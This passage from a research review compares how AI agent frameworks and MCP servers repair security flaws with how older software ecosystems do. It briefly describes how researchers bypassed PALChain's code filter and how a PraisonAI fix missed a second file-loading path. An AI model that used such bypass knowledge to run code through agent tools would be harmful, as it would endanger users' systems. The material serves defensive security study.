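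Model-to-tool flaws were particularly hard to repair. They account for 24 of the 43 failed fixes, and the whole sample contains only 52 such flaws, so at least 46% of the attempts to repair them failed. For all other flaws, the failure rate was at most 18% (19 of at least 107). This difference matters more to users of agent frameworks than the overall failure rate of 27%, because it suggests that developers can usually repair a missing permission check but often can't make model-written code or commands safe.

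Both teams judged effectiveness by hand, and neither paper describes running a standard test on every repaired version, so "no longer exploitable" means only that nobody had found a way around the repair. For example, a contributor to the Markdownify server limited its web-page tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks. A user later commented that the check was minimal and shared the weaknesses of the outside project it drew on. Because of cases like this, Shi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation" to "fix".

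Neither study recorded whether the fixes broke anything else. The MCP fixes changed an average of 204 lines in three or four files. Changes of that size could easily introduce new bugs, although a few very large fixes could account for much of the average.

### Repeated filters in PALChain

PALChain is a LangChain component that answers logic and arithmetic questions by having a model write Python code and then running it. The first version ran the code without checking it, so anyone who could manipulate the model's output could run commands on the computer. Shen and colleagues describe what happened after researchers reported this:

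1. LangChain's developers added a filter that examined the structure of the code before running it. It blocked imports and a short list of dangerous functions.
2. Researchers found a function that was missing from the list, and the bypass received its own CVE. The developers added the function.
3. Researchers then got around the filter through other features of Python, which led to a third CVE. The developers blocked those features too.

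Other ways around the filter remained. One developer decided to retitle the last change because the team could not claim that it "fixes arbitrary code execution in PALChain".

These fixes were all incomplete. Each one stopped the attack researchers reported, but Python has many ways to do the same thing, and a list of forbidden operations has to cover all of them. A list of permitted operations would be safer because it also blocks operations the developers didn't foresee. Shen and colleagues object that such a list would conflict with the purpose of an open-ended tool. That is a good objection when the tool is a general code runner, but a weaker one when it is a component that mainly does arithmetic and so needs few operations.

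LangChain moved PALChain to a separate package for experimental code. The flaw remains, so the move counts as a failed mitigation by the study's criteria. But developers now have to install the risky code deliberately, which may protect more people than extending the filter again would have.

PALChain also shows why failure rates depend on how researchers count vulnerabilities. It has one underlying problem, but a study that counts each CVE separately could record several failed repairs.

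### A second path in PraisonAI

In PALChain, attackers found new ways past the same check. A fix can also fail because developers add a check in one place but leave another route open. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) reconstructs such a case in PraisonAI, the framework with 120 advisories in half a year.

PraisonAI could automatically load tools from a local file and run the code in it, so an attacker who influenced that file could run their own code. To fix this, the developers required the person running PraisonAI to switch on local tools first. They added this check in two places but missed a third, where a feature for overriding tools loaded the same kind of file. The missed path later received its own CVE, whose advisory describes it as a bypass of the first patch.

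Garware tested both paths with a file that only recorded whether it had run. Local tools were switched off, so neither path should have run it.

| PraisonAI version | Path in the first report | Path the first fix missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Ran the file | Ran the file |
| 4.6.31 | Blocked | Ran the file |
| 4.6.32 | Blocked | Blocked |

Someone who tested version 4.6.31 with only the original attack would have concluded that the vulnerability was fixed, but the second path remained exploitable until version 4.6.32.

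A broken test can also make a fix appear to work. To check for this, Garware also ran each path with local tools switched on, which should have made the file run. If the file didn't run, Garware treated the result as inconclusive. Garware also deliberately broke the test setup in 12 ways, including a missing function and a leftover file from an earlier run, and none of them led the test to report a successful fix.

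Garware tested the loading functions by calling them directly, which shows how they behave but doesn't reproduce a complete attack over a network. Nobody else has repeated the tests. The "blocked" results apply only to these two paths, and Garware mentions that a similar flaw in another PraisonAI path was public but still unfixed.

This pilot found one incomplete fix in six cases, but it can't show how common incomplete fixes are because Garware chose the cases by hand for their suitability for reconstruction. Only the PraisonAI case had a separate second path to test, and Garware didn't search for one in the other five. Those five tests compared versions of Langroid, Agno and CrewAI before and after a fix, and in all five the fix blocked the tested behaviour.

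The intended scope of a fix can also be unclear. Earlier Langroid fixes restricted the code that the framework would run in its default mode, but a more permissive mode for trusted code still allowed dangerous operations. A later advisory classified this as a vulnerability too. Because the earlier fixes were never meant for the permissive mode, Garware did not count them as incomplete. A user of that mode might reasonably disagree, and counting them as incomplete would raise the reported failure rate.

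### Wrong and missing version numbers

Even a complete fix can leave users exposed if the records list the wrong version as fixed. The records for the first PraisonAI vulnerability listed 4.5.139, but Garware examined the published packages and found that the check first appeared in 4.5.140. Users who installed 4.5.139 would still have had the original vulnerability, and a tool that compares version numbers with the records would have reported no problem. Upgrading to 4.5.140 would have closed the reported path but not the second one.

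A flaw in a CrewAI file-writing tool let it write outside its permitted folder. The official record linked to the code change that fixed the flaw but did not give a fixed version. Other databases filled the gap with a range of affected versions that wrongly ended at 1.10.2rc1, a test release, so users would have inferred that the later stable release, 1.11.0, was safe. Garware found that 1.11.0 still had the flaw and that 1.11.1 blocked it.

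A wrong version number can stop users from checking further, whereas a missing one at least gives them a reason to check. Both also distort research. A study that used 4.5.139 as the end point for PraisonAI would record a repair before one existed, and even using the corrected version number would leave out the time until developers closed the second path.

Such errors may be fairly common in other software. *X.js* ran known exploits for Node.js packages against the versions listed as patched. Of the 906 patches the researchers could install, 94 (10%) did not stop the exploit. When the researchers tried the latest releases, the exploits still worked in only two packages. For many of the 94, the advisory may therefore have named too early a version, although others could be incomplete fixes that developers later finished.

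### Tests that accompany fixes

When developers fix a bug, they can add a test that fails if the same bug returns. Zhang, Zhang and Tan checked how often developers did this for the 409 framework bugs they studied.

| Part of the framework | Fixes | Fixes with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 82 | 54 (66%) |
| Action | 62 | 38 (61%) |
| Intelligence | 101 | 47 (47%) |
| Knowledge | 56 | 25 (45%) |
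| Infrastructure | 54 | 17 (31%) |
| Documentation | 54 | 0 |
| Total | 409 | 181 (44%) |

The researchers emphasise the 47% for the Intelligence layer, which connects the framework to the model, because this layer had the most bugs. Its share is well below those for Orchestration and Action, but close to the 51% for all fixes outside documentation and higher than the share for Infrastructure. The Intelligence layer's share may be low partly because automated tests have to imitate the replies of an outside model, which can change without notice.

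The 47% figure suggests that developers often have no dedicated test to warn them if a later change undoes a repair. The other 53% of the bugs are not necessarily likely to return, because an existing test may already cover the repaired code, or a developer may have added one later in a separate change. The figure also covers bugs of every kind, most of them unrelated to security.

A test doesn't guarantee a complete fix. In PraisonAI, a test that repeated only the reported attack would have passed while the second path was still open. A more useful test would check every path that can load a local tool and confirm that the tool doesn't run without permission.

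### Fixes and code written by AI

AI coding agents now write some security fixes, which could affect how often fixes fail. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the code changes linked to GitHub's 35,774 reviewed advisories for signs of AI agents. They found 469 advisories with some evidence of one. Of these, 448 had an agent credited in the code change itself, most often Claude. More than half of the 469 were for high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

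These numbers are probably too low, since developers don't have to disclose that they used AI. The study measured how quickly GitHub reviewed the advisories, not whether the fixes worked, so it can't show whether AI-written fixes are better or worse than others.

There is more evidence about AI-written code in general. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code that 182 open-source projects accepted between May 2025 and May 2026, recording whether and why later changes altered or removed each line. Developers changed AI-written and human-written code at similar overall rates, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for AI-written code. AI-written contributions also introduced more security weaknesses.

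The researchers identified AI-written code from names and signatures in the project history, so they would have counted code from an undisclosed agent as human-written. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are, but developers may also give agents different kinds of work, which could explain part of the difference. Review also seems to matter, since the maintenance burden of a project's AI-written code was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of code the project accepted without review.

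Benchmarks can test how well AI models maintain code under more controlled conditions. In *SWE-CI*, most models caused at least one regression in more than three quarters of the maintenance tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions in more than half. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that developers use now.

### The missing regression rate

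Studies of agent software have examined the types of fixes, how long they take and whether they resolve the reported flaw, but not how often they cause later problems. For example, *SelfHeal* (2026) sorts fixes for LLM agents by type and reports that only 5–7% required changing a prompt, but its research questions don't cover whether the fixes lasted.

The closest available measure is how often a package has another vulnerability of a type its developers had already patched. *X.js* calls this a recurrence and counts it only if the earlier patch blocked the earlier exploit. In 2026, 50 of the 56 OpenClaw advisories in the paper's dataset were recurrences. Across AI agents and tools, the typical recurrence came 11 days after the previous advisory for the same type of flaw, compared with 2.8 years in other libraries.

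The new flaw may be in a completely different part of the code, so this doesn't show that OpenClaw's fixes failed or that old bugs came back. The dataset also has only four types of vulnerability. Once a project has patched a flaw of each type, nearly every further advisory counts as a recurrence, so any project with 56 advisories is likely to have a very high share of recurrences. The short intervals are to be expected when many people are searching the same code at once.

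To measure how often fixes cause new bugs or come undone, researchers would need:

- the code change that introduced each flaw and the one that fixed it
- a repeatable test for the flaw, which they could run on every later release
- a link from each new bug to the change that caused it
- the length of time they followed each fix, including those with no later problems

Advisories often link to the code change that fixed the flaw, but some don't, which makes those fixes hard to trace. Leaving them out would bias the result if they differ from the others, for instance because developers spread them over several changes.

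*X.js* stores working tests for known vulnerabilities, including some in OpenClaw, along with the affected and patched versions. Running each test on every later release would show how often a fixed flaw became exploitable again. Finding regressive fixes would take more work, because a fix can cause a bug unrelated to the original vulnerability. Xia and Miller's method of tracking individual lines could help identify fixes that developers soon had to correct, but someone would still have to read those corrections to find out whether the original fix had caused the problem.

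## How do these findings compare with earlier software ecosystems?

Most vulnerabilities in agent software are of familiar types, but a much larger share let an attacker run code or commands than in older collections of open-source packages. Agent developers don't seem to fix flaws more slowly than other open-source maintainers. Their fixes may fail more often, but comparing the 27% failure rate in agent projects with an older estimate of 7% exaggerates the difference because the two studies counted failures differently.

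### Types of flaw

The best earlier records come from package registries, which are public collections of reusable code for a programming language. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,786 vulnerabilities up to January 2020 in npm (JavaScript) and RubyGems (Ruby). *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) covers 31,267 vulnerability reports from 2017 to January 2025 for ten languages. It includes 3,907 reports for PyPI, the Python registry that distributes LangChain and many other agent frameworks.

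In the later study, 49% of the npm reports and 14% of the PyPI reports concern packages published to do harm. The closest equivalent in agent software is OpenClaw's 1,184 malicious skills, which are not part of its advisory count. The agent studies count flaws in legitimate projects, so for a fair comparison the percentages below use the npm and PyPI studies' own counts without malicious packages.

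| | Agent projects | npm | RubyGems | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Shen and colleagues | Zerouali and colleagues | Zerouali and colleagues | Akhavani and colleagues |
| Period | Published 2025 | 2011–2020 | 2006–2020 | 2017–2025 |
| Vulnerabilities | 221 | 1,708 | 649 | 3,389 |
| Code or command execution | 25% | 8% | 11% | 6% |
| Path traversal | 18% | 19% | 2% | 6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 9% | 19% | 18% | 10% |
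| Server-side request forgery | 9% | Under 3% | Under 3% | 2% |
| SQL injection | 7% | Under 3% | 3% | 2% |

The share of code and command execution bugs is about three times as large in agent projects as in npm, and four times as large as in PyPI. The PyPI percentages may be slightly too low because Akhavani and colleagues discarded labels that MITRE considers too vague, but correcting for this would not eliminate the fourfold difference. Discarding those labels also removed many reports on denial of service and exposed information, so the table omits those types.

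The gap probably reflects what agents are for more than how carefully people write them. A registry contains many small libraries, such as date formatters, that have no reason to run outside code. A better comparison would be other programs that must run code on request, such as online notebooks for data analysis. People looking for flaws in well-known agent projects may also focus on code execution flaws because they are so severe.

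Applications that use a language model without running the code it generates seem to have different kinds of flaws. *Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, covers 50 GitHub advisories up to June 2025, including 21 for applications built around a language model, many of them chat interfaces. The most common flaws in these 21 were server-side request forgery (6) and stored cross-site scripting (5). Eighteen had a weakness label, none for code or command injection. If the true share were 25%, as in the agent projects, this result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Code execution flaws therefore seem to come with tools that run code rather than with language models in general.

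The other 29 advisories were for software that runs models on a user's own hardware, such as vLLM and llama.cpp. Denial of service (10) and remote code execution (7) were the most common types, and many of the flaws involved unsafe memory handling. Some of them let a malicious model file take over the program that loaded it. Memory flaws are typical of software in C and C++, and Akhavani and colleagues found far more of them there than in npm or PyPI. Prototype pollution, a flaw that depends on how JavaScript objects inherit properties, appears in 561 npm reports but only three PyPI reports. If a Python agent framework appeared free of this flaw compared with npm, the reason would be its language, not the work of its developers.

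Gomez-Rangel and colleagues conclude that software built around language models has no entirely new classes of vulnerability but makes some old ones more harmful. In applications, they found three flaws that specifically affected the language model or its data: a leaked access token, a leaked key and unauthorised access to chats. All three came from missing or weak access checks.

### Time from report to fix

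Earlier studies timed different parts of a vulnerability's life, so their results range from days to years. Some measure from the first report, as Shen and colleagues probably did. Sridharkumar and colleagues summarise two of these, one on npm by Decan and colleagues and one on PyPI by Alfadel and colleagues. Others measure from public disclosure, including *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017). *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) measures from the release of the first vulnerable version. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019) measured how long other packages took to adopt a fix, and later extended their study to August 2020.

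| Study | Sample | Period | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 159 vulnerabilities in agent projects | Published 2025 | Probably report to first measure | Median 11 days |
| Shi and colleagues | 41 vulnerabilities in MCP servers | To February 2026 | First public report to fixing commit | Mean 37 days |
| Decan and colleagues | About 400 vulnerabilities in npm | 2012–2017 | Report to fix | Median 11 days |
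| Alfadel and colleagues | 1,396 vulnerabilities in PyPI | 2006–2020 | Report to fix | Median two months |
| *SoK* | 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories | 2016–2026 | Report to release | Median 96 to 119 days each year |
| Zerouali and colleagues | Recent vulnerabilities in active npm and RubyGems packages | 2017–2020 | Disclosure to fixed release | 56% within a week |
| Li and Paxson | Over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects | Published 2017 | Disclosure to patch | 26% open after 30 days |
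| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | 46 fixed vulnerabilities in language-model software | To June 2025 | First affected version to fixed version | Median 41 days (applications) and 399 days (software that runs models) |
| Akhavani and colleagues | Reports from eight registries | 2017–2025 | First vulnerable version to fixed version | Mean 847 to 1,473 days |
| Robinson and colleagues | 1,515 vulnerabilities in npm | Packages listed in September 2023 | First vulnerable version to fix | Mean 4 years 11 months |
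| Chinthanet and colleagues | 1,290 npm releases with a fix | 2009–2020 | Fixed release to adoption by direct users | Median 89 or 164 days |

The study by Decan and colleagues is the closest match to the agent study by Shen and colleagues, and both found a median response time of 11 days. The exact match is a coincidence, because Shen and colleagues also counted security warnings as responses. Still, the similarity suggests that agent developers respond about as quickly as npm maintainers did a decade earlier. Long delays also look about as common. Agent developers took more than 60 days to respond to 16% of the vulnerabilities they acted on. Zerouali and colleagues found that 18% of repaired npm vulnerabilities and 10% of those in RubyGems took more than 90 days to fix after disclosure.

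Maintainers can protect users best if they have a fix ready before a vulnerability is disclosed. Sridharkumar and colleagues report that PyPI maintainers fixed 41% of the vulnerabilities only after disclosure. For npm, Zerouali and colleagues cite Decan and colleagues' finding that maintainers fixed 15% only after disclosure or not at all. The PyPI figure is much worse, although the two studies cover different years and may define disclosure differently.

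Agent developers leave a larger share of vulnerabilities open than maintainers of active npm and RubyGems packages do. They had taken no action on 28% of the 221 vulnerabilities in their projects. Among recent vulnerabilities in packages that people still maintained, excluding malicious ones, 18% in npm and 6% in RubyGems had no known fix. Some of the difference comes from reports that agent developers dispute, such as those about tools that run code by design. The share for all npm and RubyGems vulnerabilities together was higher, at 42%, but many of these were malicious packages, which a registry deletes. Active packages are the fairer comparison because the agent projects are popular.

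In the agent data, between 25% and 50% of the vulnerabilities that developers eventually acted on were still open after 30 days, compared with 26% in Li and Paxson's sample. This seems to favour older software, but Li and Paxson count from disclosure, which usually follows a private report, so maintainers have usually had extra time to work on a fix. The 26% may also refer only to vulnerabilities that had no patch at disclosure, in which case the share of all vulnerabilities still open after 30 days would be much smaller.

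### A decade of stable repair times

The Zero Day Initiative publishes the date it reported each vulnerability to the vendor and the date of public release, which avoids the usual problem of missing report dates. *SoK* sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the yearly median time from report to public release for fixed cases stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026.

The vendors' medians are all just below the initiative's 120-day limit, so many vendors probably plan their releases around it, whereas an open-source maintainer can publish a change on the day it is ready. The agent developers' median of 11 days therefore doesn't show that they are nine times as fast as the vendors.

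Repair times in this sample hardly changed even though the number of published CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The median repair time in the most recent quarter was 148 days, above the deadline, but that quarter includes only 28 fixed cases. Google Chrome's developers did not slow down either. They took a median of 50 days to fix reports from outsiders in 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026.

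These vendors are well staffed. In the same study, maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the vulnerabilities reported to them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected and checked their reports. Small agent projects and MCP servers, many of which have one developer, probably have more in common with the projects that received bulk reports.

### Age of a flaw when developers fix it

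Gomez-Rangel and colleagues conclude that flaws in language-model software take unusually long to fix. They report averages of 234 days for applications and 504 days for software that runs models, compared with about 40 days for traditional open-source projects. These figures are not directly comparable, because their averages start when the first affected version was released, possibly long before anyone knew about the flaw, while the 40-day figure, from another paper, measures a delay in patching.

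Studies that measure time the same way as Gomez-Rangel and colleagues report much longer times for older software, so language-model software looks faster on this measure. One study found averages of 847 to 1,473 days across eight registries, and another found an average of almost five years for npm. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also cite averages of about two years for the browser Chromium and seven years for the encryption library OpenSSL.

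A project that began in 2023 cannot have had a five-year-old flaw in 2025, so that conclusion would also be wrong. The longest time in the sample, 2,340 days, must come from Amazon's SageMaker software kit, the only project in the group that runs models to have begun before 2023. Without that case, the group's average falls from 504 to about 438 days. For 19 of the 46 fixed vulnerabilities, the researchers also had to assume that the flaw had existed since the project's first release.

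A registry's age affects its figures in the same way. Akhavani and colleagues report that the average lifespan of a vulnerability rose by 85% during their study, from 1,056 to 1,956 days, and treat this as a sign of declining security. Some increase is expected because the oldest undiscovered flaws get older each year. A fair comparison with agent frameworks would include only flaws that npm and PyPI maintainers fixed in the first two or three years of a package's life.

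### Adoption of fixes

Among npm packages that directly used a vulnerable package and eventually adopted its fix, the median time to adopt it was 164 days when the fix was in the latest line of versions. The median was 89 days when maintainers had also fixed an older line, perhaps because users could then update without adapting their own code. It was also shorter for high-severity flaws (91 days) than for medium-severity ones (194 days).

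Chinthanet and colleagues also examined 231 releases that contained a security fix. The median fix changed ten lines, but in 92% of the releases at least 86% of the code changes were unrelated to the fix. A developer who wants the fix therefore has to accept many other changes. Bundling can also delay a fix's release. Developers of socket.io, a communication library, merged a fix on 27 April 2012 but did not release it until 25 July.

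Warnings can arrive late too. Robinson and colleagues found that databases published npm vulnerabilities about 19 days after a fix was available, on average.

For ordinary applications built on an agent framework, the npm medians are probably a better guide than the 11-day figure for language-model projects, but both leave out users who never updated.

### Incomplete and regressive fixes

Li and Paxson's study is also the usual benchmark for failed repairs. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) reports the study's estimates that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% were regressive. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study for a figure of 12%. This is the sum of the other two figures, because the paper also counts a fix as incomplete if it introduces a new defect.

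In a larger but less sensitive count, Qi and colleagues found 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. Incomplete first fixes accounted for 641 of these (2.6% of all 25,113), and fixes that introduced bugs accounted for 119 (0.5%). Both are minimum figures, because the method detects a failed fix only if the database lists the later patch under the same CVE. The bypasses in PALChain and PraisonAI received their own CVEs, so the method could count the original fixes as successful.

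The Linux kernel has better records because its developers normally name the change they are correcting in a line that begins with "Fixes". Beale, who had AI models do the analysis and most of the writing, used these lines to count later corrections to security fixes from 2021 to 2025. There were six corrections per 100 security fixes within 180 days and nine within two years. The figures for kernel fixes in general are similar, at about five and eight.

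| Study | Sample | Period | Sign of a failed fix | Incomplete | Regressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 159 measures in agent projects | Published 2025 | Flaw still exploitable, in the researchers' judgement | 27% | Not measured |
| Shi and colleagues | 41 fixes in MCP servers | To February 2026 | Flaw still exploitable, in the researchers' judgement | 10% | Not measured |
| Li and Paxson | Over 4,000 fixes in 682 projects | Published 2017 | Later correction | 7% | 5% |
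| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches | 1999–2025 | Later patch under the same CVE | At least 2.6% | At least 0.5% |
| Beale | 7,929 kernel security fixes | 2021–2025 | Later change that names the fix | 6 corrections per 100 fixes in 180 days, both kinds together | As left |

A kernel fix can have several corrections, so six corrections per 100 fixes does not mean that 6% of fixes failed. Someone would also have to read the changes to tell incomplete fixes from regressive ones.

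Kernel data also shows that larger fixes need more corrections. For a fix that changes $s$ lines, the expected number of corrections within two years is roughly

$$N(s) = 0.004 + 0.013\, s^{0.7}$$

The formula gives about 0.07 for a ten-line fix and 0.33 for a 100-line fix, so a tenfold increase in size means about five times as many corrections. The typical kernel fix changes only about seven lines, while the MCP servers' fixes average 204. For a 204-line fix, the formula gives about 0.54, but the true figure for MCP servers would be lower even if their code followed the kernel's pattern, because fix sizes vary and the curve flattens as fixes grow.

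Fixes can also create new vulnerabilities. Beale cites Yomtov's finding that 3.2% of kernel CVEs came from changes that fixed other CVEs. This is a share of vulnerabilities, while Li and Paxson's 5% is a share of fixes, so the lower number doesn't mean kernel fixes are safer. An older study by Yin and colleagues, also cited by Beale, sampled post-release fixes for all kinds of bugs in large operating systems and judged 15% to 24% of them incorrect. No equivalent figure exists for agent frameworks, so these numbers give only a rough idea of what to expect.

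Fixes failed for the same reasons in earlier software. Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied 26 incomplete kernel fixes and found that some developers repaired a flaw in one place but overlooked similar code elsewhere. In one case, they corrected several file systems but missed another that had the same flaw. PraisonAI's developers made the same kind of mistake. Most of the kernel errors took 50 to 200 days to correct, but a misspelled variable name went unnoticed for more than four years. The researchers found the 26 cases by searching for words such as "incomplete", so the sample can't show how often fixes fail.

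### More corrections when people look harder

The number of later corrections to a fix depends on both its quality and how hard people search for flaws. In the kernel, the rate at which developers corrected fixes of a given age hardly changed from 2019 to 2025, then rose. By the third quarter of 2026, developers were fixing code more than six months old at about three times the earlier rate, after allowing for better record-keeping. The increase was similar for earlier fixes and for ordinary code.

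Beale considers AI-assisted searching the likely cause, since 30% of these fixes declared the use of AI and many came from first-time contributors. Although the old code had not become worse, a fix from 2021 could therefore count as sound in a study that ended in 2025 and as a failure in one that ended in 2026.

New fixes showed the opposite pattern. For every 1,000 security fixes from May to August 2026, developers made 25 corrections within 90 days, down from 44 in 2025. The newer fixes may have been better or easier to make, or developers may have been too busy with old code to check them. Corrections over the next year or two should show which explanation is right.

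Comparing agent software in 2026 with older software in 2017 is risky because many people were using AI tools to search the most popular agent projects for flaws, and the projects Li and Paxson studied had no such attention. People would find more flaws and more failed fixes in the agent projects even if the code were equally good.

### Comparing 27% with 7%

The 27% failure rate for agent projects includes warnings and moves to an experimental package, which would not count as fixes in a study of patches. Without them, the rate is 18% to 21%.

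The researchers also detected failed fixes differently. Shen and colleagues judged whether each flaw was still exploitable, even if no one had tried to repair it again. Li and Paxson relied on later corrections, which happen only after someone notices a failure and responds. In PALChain, their method would detect the failure of the first filters, which developers had to extend, but not the weaknesses that remained when developers moved the component elsewhere.

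If later corrections reveal only a third of all incomplete fixes, a measured rate of 7% corresponds to a true rate of 21%, and the gap disappears. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it could be low. In the kernel, only about 60% of the corrections made within three years of a fix came in the first 180 days, and some faulty fixes are never corrected.

Li and Paxson's 682 projects also covered a much wider range of software than the 50 agent projects. Repeated failures in one difficult component, such as PALChain, have more effect on a sample of 159 than on one of more than 4,000.

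There is no reason to think that repairs fail more often in MCP servers than elsewhere, because the interval around their 10% failure rate easily includes 7%. A higher rate in agent projects than in older software is plausible but unproven.

Comparisons within Shen and colleagues' data avoid most of these problems because the same researchers judged every case. At least 46% of the measures against model-to-tool flaws failed, compared with at most 18% for other flaws. But 17 of the failures involved only warnings or relocation. If all 17 concerned model-to-tool flaws, excluding them would reduce the 46% to as little as 20%. Attempts to repair these flaws would then fail about as often as other repairs, and the main difference would be that developers more often warn users instead of changing the code. Users remain exposed whether a repair fails or developers only warn them, but better testing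 of fixes would help only when developers attempt a repair.
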